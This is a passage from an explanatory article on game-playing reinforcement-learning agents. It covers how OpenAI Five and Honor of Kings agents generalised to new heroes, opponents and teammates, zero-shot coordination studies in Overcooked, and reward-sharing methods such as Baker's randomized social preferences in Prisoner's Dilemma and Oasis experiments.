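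During the Arena, an OpenAI developer gave a related explanation in a Reddit question session opened by nadipity, a member of the team. The developer wrote that the agents greatly underestimated how well a five-hero attack would work against people because they had only played themselves. The agents coordinated such attacks better than human teams could, but in training they had always faced equally coordinated defenders. If so, attacking as a group was a good strategy against most people, even though it left the agents open to split-pushing.

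Scripts and missing information caused other weaknesses. The agents sometimes placed four wards, which provide vision, on the same spot. The developers suspected that they were making room for better items, since scripts decided when to buy wards and which items to keep at hand. The network also received no information about where some area attacks had landed, so heroes walked into them and left only after taking damage. Brockman called the scripts a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but thought the agents could learn to deal with invisibility.

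To measure the reward's contribution, OpenAI would have had to train a second team with different event weights and let the same people try split-pushing against it. Berner and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Variety in the training games

OpenAI prepared the agents for unfamiliar opponents mainly by varying the training games. It chose both teams' heroes at random and changed the items they bought, so that the agents would meet opponents with unfamiliar equipment. Heroes also started with slightly different amounts of gold and experience, and with different levels, armour, speed, strength and rates of recovery. OpenAI had learned the value of this variation from an early one-against-one agent, which played poorly against people until its developers randomised the properties of units in training.

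The 20% of games against older versions added some variety in how opponents played. Each of the N old versions has a score qᵢ, and the system picks version i with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^(qᵢ). Whenever the current agent beats version i, that version's score changes as follows:

qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N × pᵢ)

If the old version wins, its score stays the same. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for the system picking some opponents less often than others. On average, the score of a version that the current agent always beats falls twice as fast as the score of one that it beats half the time, so training concentrates on old versions that can still win. A new version enters the pool every ten iterations, starting with the highest score in the pool at that time.

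In an experiment in *Honor of Kings Arena*, an agent trained without such a mixture learned to exploit one opponent but became a worse player in general. The researchers trained agent A against a hand-written program, then trained agent B against a frozen copy of A. B beat A in every game but won only 81% of its games against the hand-written program, compared with 91% for A.

Apart from the lane penalty, none of this variety involved the reward. Destroying a tower earned the same amount whichever heroes attacked it and whichever version defended it. OpenAI Five's success against new opponents is therefore partly due to how its designers chose the training games, and not only to the event weights. How much each measure contributed is unknown, because Berner and colleagues did not train agents without this variety and test them against people.

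Random equipment and starting values put the agents in many different situations, but versions of the same network chose the strategy on both sides. The agents could therefore still be unprepared for a strategy that none of those versions used, such as sustained split-pushing.

### Seventeen heroes out of 117

The agents could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and their human opponents had to choose from the same 17. OpenAI began with heroes it thought would be easy to learn, mostly ones that attack from a distance and have simple abilities, and later added close-range fighters and support heroes. The agents had 18 heroes until a new version of the game changed Lich so much that OpenAI removed him.

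The matches against OG tested the agents against unfamiliar players, but with heroes they already knew very well. A pool of 17 heroes allows 6,188 different teams of five, and 45,000 years of play amounts to roughly half a billion 45-minute games, so each line-up would have appeared more than 100,000 times on average.

In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues trained agents with pools of up to 80 heroes. Early in training, agents with 80 heroes learned about 20% more slowly than those with 17, so they needed about a quarter more training to reach the same rating. All the rating games used the same five heroes, so the experiment measured how much learning the other 75 slowed progress with those five. It did not measure how well the agents played the other 75.

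Each hero appears less than a quarter as often in a random draw from 80 heroes as in a draw from 17. If the agents had learned every hero separately, the slowdown would have been several times larger. Much of what they learned must therefore apply to any hero, such as when to retreat or which building to attack.

The full-scale attempt went less well. After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, including Pudge and Mirana, whose abilities work in ways the original heroes' did not. With the added heroes, the agents reached about the 95th percentile of human players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, the larger pool might need better matchmaking, or the new heroes might need more time to catch up, but it had not investigated which explanation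 was right.

OpenAI's developers thought that adding more heroes would take a lot of engineering and teach them little. A player in the Reddit session objected that 117 heroes allow about 167.5 million line-ups, so OpenAI Five had mastered only 0.0037% of them. That figure overstates the difficulty, because the agents did not have to learn each line-up from scratch. The player also doubted that more hardware alone would be enough to go from 17 heroes to 117, and OpenAI's experiments do not show whether it would. The 80-hero test covered only early training, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown could get worse later. The 25-hero attempt had not reached professional level.

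### Keeping the agent through new versions of the game

Valve changes Dota's rules, items and heroes several times a year, and OpenAI also kept adding to what its agents could see and do. Training from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so the team modified the existing network and continued training it, a method they called surgery. They performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months.

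Suppose that a layer of the network computes y = Wx, where x is a list of inputs and W contains the learned weights. To add new inputs x′, such as the time until certain creatures reappear, the engineers extended this to

y = Wx + W′x′

and set W′ to zero. At first the output is exactly the same as before, so the agent loses no skill. Training then moves W′ away from zero if the new information is useful.

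When the team doubled the size of the network's memory in August 2018, it gave the new memory units small random weights, because with zero weights they would all have received identical updates and stayed identical. The team made these weights as large as it could without noticeably lowering the agent's rating. After each surgery, training ran for several hours with a learning rate of zero so that the optimiser's running averages could settle. The engineers also had to convert all the older versions in the opponent pool correctly, because a faulty conversion would have permanently weakened the opponents the agent practised against.

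When a new version of Dota came out, it was often enough to switch the training games to it, because the old agent played well enough to adapt. The agents got the last big update only eight days before they played OG. Surgery, which adapted a trained agent to a changed network or game, sometimes failed without an error message, and the agents behaved strangely after a restart. The original run also stopped improving at a lower level than Rerun, which needed no surgery.

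These updates also tested the reward, because they added items and abilities and changed the map. The designers made only minor tweaks to the event weights they had chosen at the start, and Rerun then learned to play the final version from scratch with the final reward weights. This is good evidence that the reward transferred from one version of Dota to another. The test was fairly easy, though, because every version had gold, towers, barracks and an ancient, and gold and towers still helped a team win. A version in which teams won by some other means might have required a different list of events.

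New game versions required more changes to the agents than to the reward. According to the developers, the agents needed extra training for every new version. This was one reason OpenAI did not keep the Arena open, since an agent that was no longer trained would have fallen a little further behind with each update. Berner and colleagues do not report how much skill the agents lost on the first day of a new version, which would be the most direct measure of how well the policy transferred without further training.

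### A benchmark for unfamiliar heroes

*Honor of Kings Arena* tests agents on heroes they have not trained with, which OpenAI's matches did not do. It uses the one-against-one version of Tencent's game, with 20 heroes. An agent can play any hero against any of the 20, including the same one, which makes 400 tasks. The hand-written opponent plays at about the level of a human beginner. An agent can learn to beat it in about six hours on 128 processor cores, so teams much smaller than OpenAI's can run such experiments.

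The researchers trained an agent to play the hero Diaochan against another Diaochan, controlled by the hand-written program. It won 90% of these games. They then kept the agent on Diaochan and changed the opponent's hero, playing 98 rounds per test. The win rate dropped sharply, and against some heroes the agent never won. It also dropped sharply when the agent controlled a different hero against Diaochan. The same button can trigger a different ability on another hero, so much of what the agent had learned no longer applied.

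Training on five heroes instead of one improved the results in all the tests, as did distillation, in which the researchers trained a single network to imitate five specialised ones. Agents trained on the hero Buzhihuowu controlled other heroes better than agents trained on Diaochan.

These remedies changed what the agents practised but not the reward rules. The benchmark's basic reward covers gold, health, deaths and towers for every hero, so it makes sense whichever hero an agent plays. An agent trained on it can still fail completely with an unfamiliar hero. Even with a reward that suits all 20 heroes, a policy can learn to play them all only if the training games include enough of them.

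OpenAI Five probably depended on the same kind of variety, though the comparison is loose. The Diaochan agent trained with one hero and OpenAI Five with 17. OpenAI published no results for a fully trained agent playing a hero it had never practised. One developer reported rapid improvement on completely new heroes but called the evidence anecdotal. The benchmark leaves out the team versions of the game because cooperation would have made generalisation harder to measure. Its results therefore apply to new heroes and opponents, but cannot show how a shared reward affects an agent's ability to play with new teammates.

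## Testing with new teammates

OpenAI Five's matches against people tested it with unfamiliar opponents. Its training had prepared it less well for unfamiliar teammates, because each hero's four teammates had always been copies of the same network. Researchers use the term "zero-shot coordination" for an agent's cooperation, without further learning, with a partner it did not train with.

### OpenAI Five with people on its team

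OpenAI had considered staging a cooperative match at The International but assumed the agents would need special training for it, and was "very surprised" by how well they did without any. At the event where the agents beat OG, well-known Dota figures played a show match with three agents on their team, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. The public Arena then offered a cooperative mode, in which people played 35,466 games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). WIN.gg reports 18,689 players.

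These numbers measure how popular the cooperative mode was. OpenAI announced a win rate for the competitive games but not for the cooperative ones, and it published no comparison of the mixed teams with teams of five people or five agents. The evidence for how well the agents cooperated is testimony. OpenAI's testers said that they felt supported, learned something and had fun. The presenter Sheever said that an agent playing the hero Viper had given its life for her. At a team spirit of 1, training favours a sacrifice if a teammate gains more reward than the agent loses, so her account is plausible, but the death could as easily have resulted from a misjudged fight.

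Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that when mixed teams of humans and agents did well in Dota and in a capture-the-flag game, the advantage may have come from the agents' individual skill rather than from cooperation. A team with three or four superhuman players can win even if they coordinate badly with their human teammates.

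### Two studies in Honor of Kings

Tencent's researchers measured some of what OpenAI had supported only with testimony. In each of two studies, 30 experienced *Honor of Kings* players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, joined teams of agents against a fixed team of opponents. The players did not know which kind of agent they were playing with. The researchers also slowed the agents' reactions to make them closer to those of strong players.

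Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, started with agents as strong as Wukong, the system that Tencent had presented in 2020. The opponents were five of the same agents, so a team without people would have won about half its games. The mixed teams had the following win rates:

| Team | Agents that don't communicate | Agents that follow commands at random | Agents that choose which commands to follow |
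|---|---|---|---|
| One top-30% player, four agents | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One top-1% player, four agents | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two top-1% players, three agents | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three top-1% players, two agents | 8% | 3% | 18% |

The agents play better than the people, so a mixed team would lose more often even with perfect coordination. The last column gives a better idea of how much poor coordination hurt the team's results. In this version, people and agents could send each other commands. Each command consisted of one of 144 squares on the map, something to do there and a time limit of 20 seconds. One network was trained on expert games to predict where a good player would go next, and the agents used its predictions to send commands. Another learned to choose which of the commands it received was most worth following.

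To teach the agents to carry out commands, the researchers added a reward for the distance an agent had closed since the previous step. Like OpenAI's reward for health, this reward is based on a change in a score, so an agent can't gain reward by walking back and forth. The weight on this reward had to be set carefully, because when it was very high, the agents carried out nearly every command but won far fewer games. Some commands were bad and could get them killed.

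Communication raised the win rate by 10 to 14 points in all four line-ups. The agents could not send commands to one another in these games, so the gain came from their exchanges with people. Poorer coordination, not just weaker human play, therefore explains part of the silent teams' lower win rate. If participants divided their games evenly among the three kinds of agent, each figure for a single human player is based on about 100 games, so the size of each gain is uncertain. Participants rated the silent agents 2.5 to 2.7 out of 5 overall and the agents that chose among commands 4.3 to 4.5. They rated agents that followed commands at random 1.2 to 1.3, so a teammate that responds badly can be worse than one that doesn't respond.

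In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked participants what they wanted from a game. A high personal performance score got more votes than victory, and participants also wanted to take part in team fights, collect resources and have highlights such as double kills. The study describes the Wukong agent as trained to win, but the agent's reward was Tencent's hand-set list, which included nothing about what a human teammate wanted.

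The researchers first tried adding a reward for the human's success to the agents' own reward. In tests with a network that imitates human players, the agents followed this teammate around for the whole game and won far less often. They were earning reward for successes that the teammate would have had anyway. The researchers then trained another network to predict how well the human would do with ordinary Wukong agents, and rewarded only the improvement:

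human gain = the human's actual reward − the reward predicted with ordinary teammates

This resembles a difference reward, with a learned prediction in place of a replay without the agent. Each participant played 20 games, some with Wukong and some with the human-gain agents:

| Result for the human player | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, human gain | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
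| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation rate | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Overall rating of the agents, 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

A rating of 3 meant that the agents were about as good to play with as people. Wukong reached that level only among the strongest players. Some participants wrote that it rarely paid attention to what they were doing, or left them feeling "isolated and undervalued". In one scene, a Wukong agent competed with a participant for a monster's resources, whereas a human-gain agent left the monster to the participant.

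Participants preferred the human-gain agents even though they won fewer games with them and earned an extra $2 for each win. The fall in win rate may be partly due to chance. If participants split their games evenly, each win rate is based on 150 games, too few to establish a difference of four or five percentage points. But the win rate also fell slightly in simulations with 10,000 games per agent.

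The improvement in ratings is not due to the reward alone. The human-gain agents had practised with the imitation human in half of their training games, while Wukong had trained only with other agents. But practice alone was not enough, because the agents that followed their teammate around had practised in the same way without the same improvement.

### How separate training runs become incompatible

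Agents that play perfectly with their own copies can fail with an equally good partner. For example, suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor, and each can keep to its left or its right. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass and each earns 1. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing.

If an agent's partner keeps left with probability q, the agent's average reward is q for keeping left and 1 − q for keeping right, so left is better whenever q is above 0.5. In self-play the partner is a copy of the agent, so if the network starts with a slight preference for left, keeping left gives both agents a higher average reward. Training strengthens the preference until both always keep left. In a run that starts with a slight preference for right, both end up always keeping right. Each pair gets a perfect score, but an agent from one run will collide every time with an agent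 from the other.

Such arbitrary but workable habits are called conventions. Researchers look for incompatible conventions through cross-play, which puts agents from separate training runs on the same team. If left and right are equally likely to emerge in the corridor, the average score is 1 in self-play and 0.5 in cross-play. With k equally good conventions, the cross-play score would be 1/k. The number of possible conventions grows quickly with team size, since four agents can divide four destinations in 24 ways.

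The conventions that agents learn can be hard for a person to guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to play the cooperative card game Hanabi by hinting "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

New opponents cause less trouble than new teammates. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that has prepared for the best possible opponent can only gain from its opponent's mistakes. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, an agent gets a reward of 7 instead of the expected 3 because its opponent plays badly. In a similar game with a shared reward, it gets 1 instead of the expected 8 because its partner plays badly. OpenAI Five's victories over people are therefore weak evidence of how well it would play alongside them.

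The corridor's reward has no shaping and is exactly what the designer wants, yet agents from different runs still collide. Shaping can influence which convention they learn. If a designer adds 0.1 for keeping left, left becomes the better choice whenever q is above 0.45, so runs that start close to evenly balanced will all settle on left. Two laboratories that use this bonus will tend to produce compatible agents, but those agents will collide with agents from a laboratory that adds the bonus for keeping right.

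### The first Overcooked experiments

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues built for their 2019 study. Two cooks receive a reward of 20 for putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and serving it in a dish. Designers also set shaping rewards by hand for putting an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup.

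Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players. They used half of the recordings to make a practice partner for agents and the other half to make a separate stand-in for people in the tests.

Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the stand-in for a human player they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with a partner that imitated people did much better with the stand-in. The stand-in's mistakes don't account for the self-play agents' lower scores, because an agent trained with the stand-in itself scored far higher with it. Training a population of agents together did not solve the problem, probably because its members adapted to one another. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

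In one of their illustrations, a good plan fails because the human doesn't follow it. A soup is ready, and the best plan is for the human to add an onion to another pot while the agent serves the soup. The human goes for a dish instead. An agent that expects the human to follow the best plan keeps walking towards its own dish, so both cooks try to serve the same soup and nobody fills the other pot.

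All these agents had the same task and earned their reward from the same soups, so the improvement came from changing their training partners.

### Partners trained with different weights

Two laboratories that both want their agents to serve soup may choose different shaping weights. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) tested this case in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*. All agents had the same sparse reward for delivering orders, but each test partner had trained with its own random weights, between 0 and 10, on six shaping rewards. Three were for the usual events: placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up a soup. The others were for being close to a dish dispenser, a pot or a soup.

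Powell and colleagues built on an existing method called TrajeDi, which trains a population of agents with an incentive to behave differently from one another, and one more agent that learns to play well with all of them. Only this last agent is tested. The researchers ran the method ten times, each time with different shaping weights, and combined the last agent from each run into an ensemble that takes whichever action gets the most votes. For comparison, they built another ensemble from runs that all used the standard weights.

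They chose the varied weights in four ways. The simplest was to draw them at random. To spread them more evenly, the researchers divided the range of each weight into ten bands and used every band once. They also trained a small network to predict which weights would lead to many deliveries, and asked a language model to propose weights that were both varied and effective. The scores below count only the sparse reward:

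| Method | Random3 kitchen | Random0_Medium kitchen | Unident_S kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method, one agent | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ensemble, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ensemble, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ensemble, language model's weights | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
| Ensemble, evenly spread weights | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ensemble, weights predicted to do well | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

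In the Random3 kitchen, voting alone raised the score from 20.6 to 67.4. Spreading the weights evenly then nearly doubled it, to 131.4.

Variety probably isn't the only reason for the second increase. The weights that the network predicted would do well were the least varied of the four sets, yet they gave the best results in two kitchens. Some of the gain may come from weights that teach an agent to serve soup better than the standard weights do. The random weights are a cleaner test of variety because nobody selected them for performance, and they raised the ensemble's score by 27% to 51%.

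The experiment also doesn't measure how much harm a difference in weights does, because all the test partners had random weights and there is no matching score for partners with the standard weights. Some partners may also have cooked badly, since an agent that earns a large reward for being close to a pot has a reason to stay there. All the partners were simulated agents trained with the same algorithm, and they played only one game.

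### Hidden preferences

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) had already used random weights to prepare agents for people with their own preferences. In one of its kitchens, cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away. The self-play agents in the experiment all learned to make onion soup. An agent that has practised only with them keeps adding onions even when a human partner is fetching tomatoes, and the mixed soup is worthless.

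Their method, hidden-utility self-play, gives each practice partner a reward that the other agent can't see:

hidden reward = w₁ × (event 1) + w₂ × (event 2) + …

The events include picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and the weights w are random. OpenAI Five's reward table has much the same form, but here nobody has to find good weights. For each set of weights, the researchers train a pair of agents, one to maximise the hidden reward and the other the real one. They keep the partners with hidden rewards, discard those that behave too much alike, and train a final agent with the rest. This agent always maximises the real reward, and has to infer its partner's hidden reward from the partner's actions so far.

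Yu and colleagues proved that any fixed human strategy can be reproduced with some hidden reward. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt to the agent, and random weights on a short list of events can reproduce only some strategies. Even so, their agents scored higher than agents from earlier methods when paired with real people, hand-written partners and models that imitate humans, and participants rated them the most helpful.

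The method did poorly in the tests by Powell and colleagues, scoring 26.8 in the Random3 kitchen and about the same as the standard method in the other two kitchens. The ensembles had an advantage because they combined the votes of ten agents, while the hidden-utility agent acted alone. The results still suggest that random preferences don't prepare an agent for every kind of partner.

The closest equivalent in Dota was OpenAI's brief use of a random team spirit, but Berner and colleagues do not report testing whether it helped with new teammates.

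### Blocked states and written partners

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the partners by penalising them for getting close to particular situations. If a partner's usual route to the pot is blocked in this way, it has to find another route or divide the work differently. For each blocked state, the partner loses

α / (distance from the blocked state + a small constant)

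where α sets the size of the penalty. As training goes on, the method chooses fewer states that the task can't do without, such as picking up a plate, because a partner that can't do its job is of little use for practice. The agent that will take the test trains with these partners and with its own copies. It keeps the original reward and receives no information about which states its partner is avoiding.

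The researchers compared this method with plain self-play in Overcooked and in a task where four agents start at the centre of a 5 × 5 grid and have to reach four different destinations:

| Task | Self-play: with copies | Self-play: in cross-play | State blocking: with copies | State blocking: in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 990 | 77 | 982 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit kitchen | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |
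| Coordination Ring kitchen | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room kitchen | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination kitchen | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |

Both kinds of practice partner were necessary. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies. Agents can score about the same with copies as in cross-play and still not be very good. An earlier method, MEP, scored 87 with copies and 83 in cross-play in the same kitchen.

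The cross-play partners in the table came from other runs of the same method, which makes the test easier if the method produces adaptable agents. Kang and colleagues therefore also tested their agents with partners from other methods and with 40 people, who played 60-second games. State blocking again gave the best results. With people, its agents scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants rated their cooperation the smoothest.

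*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) creates partners without training them on a reward. A language model describes different ways of playing, such as specialising in bringing onions to the pot, and writes a program for each, which it revises after feedback from test games. The agent then trains alongside these programs on the ordinary team reward.

Teiletche and colleagues tested the agents on four tasks, with hand-written partners that neither the agents nor the language model had encountered. PopGen had the highest average score on all four, but on two of them its lead over the best other method was within the variation between runs. In Overcooked, its agents averaged 31 with whichever partner gave the lowest score, compared with 11 for the best other method and 0 for agents trained with self-play partners. Results varied widely between PopGen runs, with a standard deviation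 of 45. The study had no human participants.

The division of labour in Overcooked helps explain the difference. The self-play partners mostly fetched onions, so agents that practised with them never learned to fetch any. PopGen's agents split their work almost evenly between fetching onions, starting the pot, scooping soup and serving it. Variety mattered more than the number of partners. When the researchers filled all eight places in the practice group with one or two different behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more behaviours, the worst results improved sharply.

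In another experiment, the language model wrote reward functions for the same descriptions, and the researchers used them to train partners. These partners behaved as described in 43% of test games on average, compared with 66% for the programs, and agents that practised with them did worse on all four tasks. A reward specifies a behaviour only indirectly, because an agent can often earn it by doing something else.

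### The reward's share of the blame

The four-destination task gives the clearest evidence against self-play. All agents share a reward that depends only on how many destinations they cover. Yet self-play agents lose 92% of their score in cross-play, and state blocking recovers nearly all of it without changing the tested agent's reward. Replacing a hand-crafted reward with a perfect one would therefore not be enough to make self-play agents work well with new teammates.

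Different shaping weights probably make the problem worse, as in the corridor with opposite bonuses, but nobody has measured by how much. Researchers could measure this by training some agents with identical weights and others with different weights, each in a separate run, and comparing the two groups' cross-play scores. Powell and colleagues tested only agents with different weights.

In *Honor of Kings*, the reward has a more direct effect. It gives an agent little reason to leave a monster for a human teammate who wants it, so an agent that takes the monster hasn't necessarily misunderstood a convention. In Overcooked, a cook often needs its partner to score, so practice with varied partners can teach it to help even though it earns reward only for soup. Four strong agents in *Honor of Kings* can often win while ignoring the fifth player. More varied practice might help them win with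 people, but it would not give them a reason to improve a teammate's performance score. These teammates at least share the goal of winning, unlike partners with conflicting interests.

How OpenAI Five's reward and self-play training affected its cooperation with people is unknown, because OpenAI published no measure of how well teams of humans and agents coordinated. OpenAI could have run a good test with OpenAI Five and Rerun, which came from separate training runs with almost the same reward and could play the same version of Dota. Berner and colleagues report games between the two but none with both on the same team. Putting them on the same team would have shown whether the two runs had learned compatible conventions, without differences between humans and AI complicating the result.

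## Testing where teams are not fixed and interests conflict

Team spirit, OpenAI Five's rule for blending a hero's reward with its team's average, relies on each agent knowing who its teammates are and on no teammate having a reason to turn against it. Dota meets both conditions because it fixes the teams before play starts and all five heroes on a team win or lose together.

In many situations, which researchers call mixed-motive, agents' interests partly align and partly conflict, and nobody assigns the agents to teams. Du and colleagues write that an agent meeting strangers in such a setting has to cooperate with those who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it. A fixed sharing rule can teach an agent to cooperate but gives it no practice at resisting exploitation.

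### What full sharing teaches

The simplest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, used a version with these payoffs:

| Player's move | Partner's move | Player's own payoff | Average of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
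| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −2 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 |

A selfish player earns 2 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. Under full sharing (τ = 1), each player's reward is the average in the last column, so it earns 1 more by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

Less sharing would be enough. Cooperating costs a player 2 and brings its partner 4. If each player keeps a share s of its own payoff and receives a share 1 − s of its partner's, cooperating is better when

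4(1 − s) > 2s

or when s is less than two-thirds. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this limit the game's symmetrical self-interest level and use it to measure how hard it is to make cooperation worthwhile. In a team of two, a player keeps 1 − τ/2 of its own payoff, so the limit corresponds to a team spirit of two-thirds.

Above that value, cooperating is the best move against every partner, so training gives the agent no reason to pay attention to what its partner does. Suppose it then plays ten rounds of the original game against an agent that always defects. It loses 20 and the defector gains 40. If it had also defected, it would have lost nothing. Its training reward would still be higher for cooperating, because the average payoff is 10 when it cooperates and 0 when it defects.

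The agent loses because the sharing applied only to its training reward. If the two players had to split their actual payoffs equally, the cooperator would earn 1 per round. Willis and colleagues study this kind of sharing, in which players make a binding agreement before the game, for example through a legal contract or a program that transfers payoffs automatically. A designer who writes a training reward cannot bind other people's agents in this way.

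Even with a binding agreement, the best way to share rewards depends on whose actions affect whom. Willis and colleagues give an example with three players in a ring, where a player who cooperates loses 1 unit of reward and the next player gains 3. If each player shares equally with the other two, each can keep at most three-fifths of their own reward without making defection worthwhile. If each player shares only with the one whose cooperation helps them, each can keep up to three-quarters.

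### Random and uncertain preferences

Baker, a researcher at OpenAI, argues against training agents to be purely prosocial, meaning they always value other agents' rewards. Once deployed, such agents will meet uncooperative people, as well as agents trained by malicious or careless developers. If they saw only cooperation in training, nobody can predict how they will respond to a defector.

Ordinary selfish training doesn't solve the problem either. Two players who meet repeatedly can both do well with a strategy like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An agent that practises against tit-for-tat learns to cooperate, and one that practises half the time against tit-for-tat and half against a partner that always defects should learn to follow its partner's lead. But when two selfish agents learn together, both usually end up always defecting, so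 neither gets this varied practice.

Baker's method creates the variety by changing how much the agents care about each other. Before each training game, the program divides the agents into random groups, some of which may contain only one agent. Each agent then gets a random weight between 0 and 1 for itself and for every other member of its group. The program scales each agent's weights to add up to 1 and gives everyone outside the group a weight of zero. Agent i's training reward is

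r′ᵢ = Tᵢ₁r₁ + Tᵢ₂r₂ + … + Tᵢₙrₙ

where r₁ to rₙ are the rewards from the game and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Team spirit fits the same formula, with a weight of 1 − 0.8τ for the hero itself and τ/5 for each teammate. OpenAI Five's heroes all used the same weights, whereas Baker's agents had different ones in every game.

For example, an agent that draws 0.9 for itself and 0.3 for its partner ends up with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. It keeps more than two-thirds of its own payoff, so it would do better to defect in a single round. Its partner might draw 0.4 for itself and 0.6 for the agent, and do better to cooperate. In three-eighths of two-agent games, a given agent would do better to cooperate in a single round, so agents meet both friendly and unfriendly partners.

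The agents also can't be sure which kind of partner they have. Each agent receives its own noisy reading of every weight:

T̃ᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ + random noise

The program sets the typical size of the noise separately for each agent and each weight, from 0 to a maximum called σ_max, and gives the agent the noise level of each reading. One agent may therefore know that they are allies while the other must infer this from its partner's behaviour.

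Baker tested the agents in the original selfish game by setting each agent's weight to 1 for itself and 0 for everyone else, with no noise. He could do this because the networks receive the weights as inputs. The agents were no longer rewarded for helping others, so that reward could not explain any cooperation in the test.

### When reciprocity emerged

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents learned to defect in every round. Agents trained with Baker's method learned to cooperate with their own copies, and did so sooner when σ_max was higher. They also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This direct reciprocity protects an agent from the losses an unconditional cooperator would suffer.

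The most important experiment for a designer who uses full sharing varied how equal the weights were. Baker counted agents as reciprocal if they defected at least one more time against an agent that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity emerged sooner when the weights varied more and when uncertainty was greater. It never emerged when group members shared their rewards almost equally and there was no uncertainty.

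A likely reason is that when rewards are shared equally and agents have full information, they have nothing to learn from a partner's behaviour. An agent whose inputs show whether its partner is a teammate or a stranger should always cooperate with a teammate and always defect against a stranger. By the end of their training, OpenAI Five's heroes also shared rewards fully and knew who their teammates were, and those teammates stayed on their side throughout.

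Differences in the agents' information also matter. When Baker gave both agents identical noisy readings, they never became reciprocal and went back to constant defection. When they had the same level of uncertainty but different readings, they learned to cooperate but often kept cooperating with a partner that always defected. Reciprocity became much more stable when Baker replaced each agent with an older version of itself 10% of the time, much as OpenAI Five played some games against its past versions.

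Indirect reciprocity, in which an agent judges others by how they treat third parties, was harder to produce. Two of three agents played at a time while the third watched, and they took turns watching. In one test, an agent watched a program that always cooperated or always defected, and played it only in the final round. Agents trained with uncertainty defected more often against the defector. Selfish agents and agents trained without uncertainty didn't learn to do this.

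In another test, an agent first played a few rounds with a cooperative partner, and later chose how to treat that partner and a known defector. In some runs it cooperated up to 60% more with the partner, but this was far from consistent. Baker later found that reputations emerged much more reliably if some weights were negative, so that some agents gained from others' losses.

### Forming a team during the game

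Baker also tested whether agents could form teams that nobody had assigned. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each agent chooses one other agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other earn 2 each. If the choice is one-sided, the agent that made it loses 2 and the one it chose gains 1. An agent in a pair can therefore earn 3 instead of 2 by switching to a new partner that also chooses it, while the old partner still does.

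In games with five players, selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that usually lasted for most of the game. Greater uncertainty made the pairs more stable. So did dividing the agents into groups during training, rather than having every agent give some weight to all the others.

Oasis, a simulated physical world, is a harder test. Three agents must eat to survive and can attack one another, but there is only enough food for two. Each agent earns 1 for every step it survives and loses 100 when it dies, then returns to the game. Selfish agents died often, and fairly equally. With random preferences and σ_max at 1, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, evidently because the other two had allied to keep it from the food.

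The average reward rose and total deaths fell, but this kind of team formation is hardly benevolent. Learning it was also inefficient, since 1,000 rounds of training took about 3.8 million games. When Baker assigned two agents to a fixed team from the start, they controlled the food more reliably and earned more. A fixed sharing rule is the better choice if the designer knows the teams in advance.

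### Uniform and mixed groups

Baker changed each agent's preferences from game to game. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave each agent a permanent preference and studied what happens when agents in the same population have different ones. They borrowed the idea of social value orientation from psychology, where it describes how people weigh their own outcomes against other people's. They first express the division of rewards as an angle:

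θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent earns 3 while the others average 1, the angle is about 18°. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

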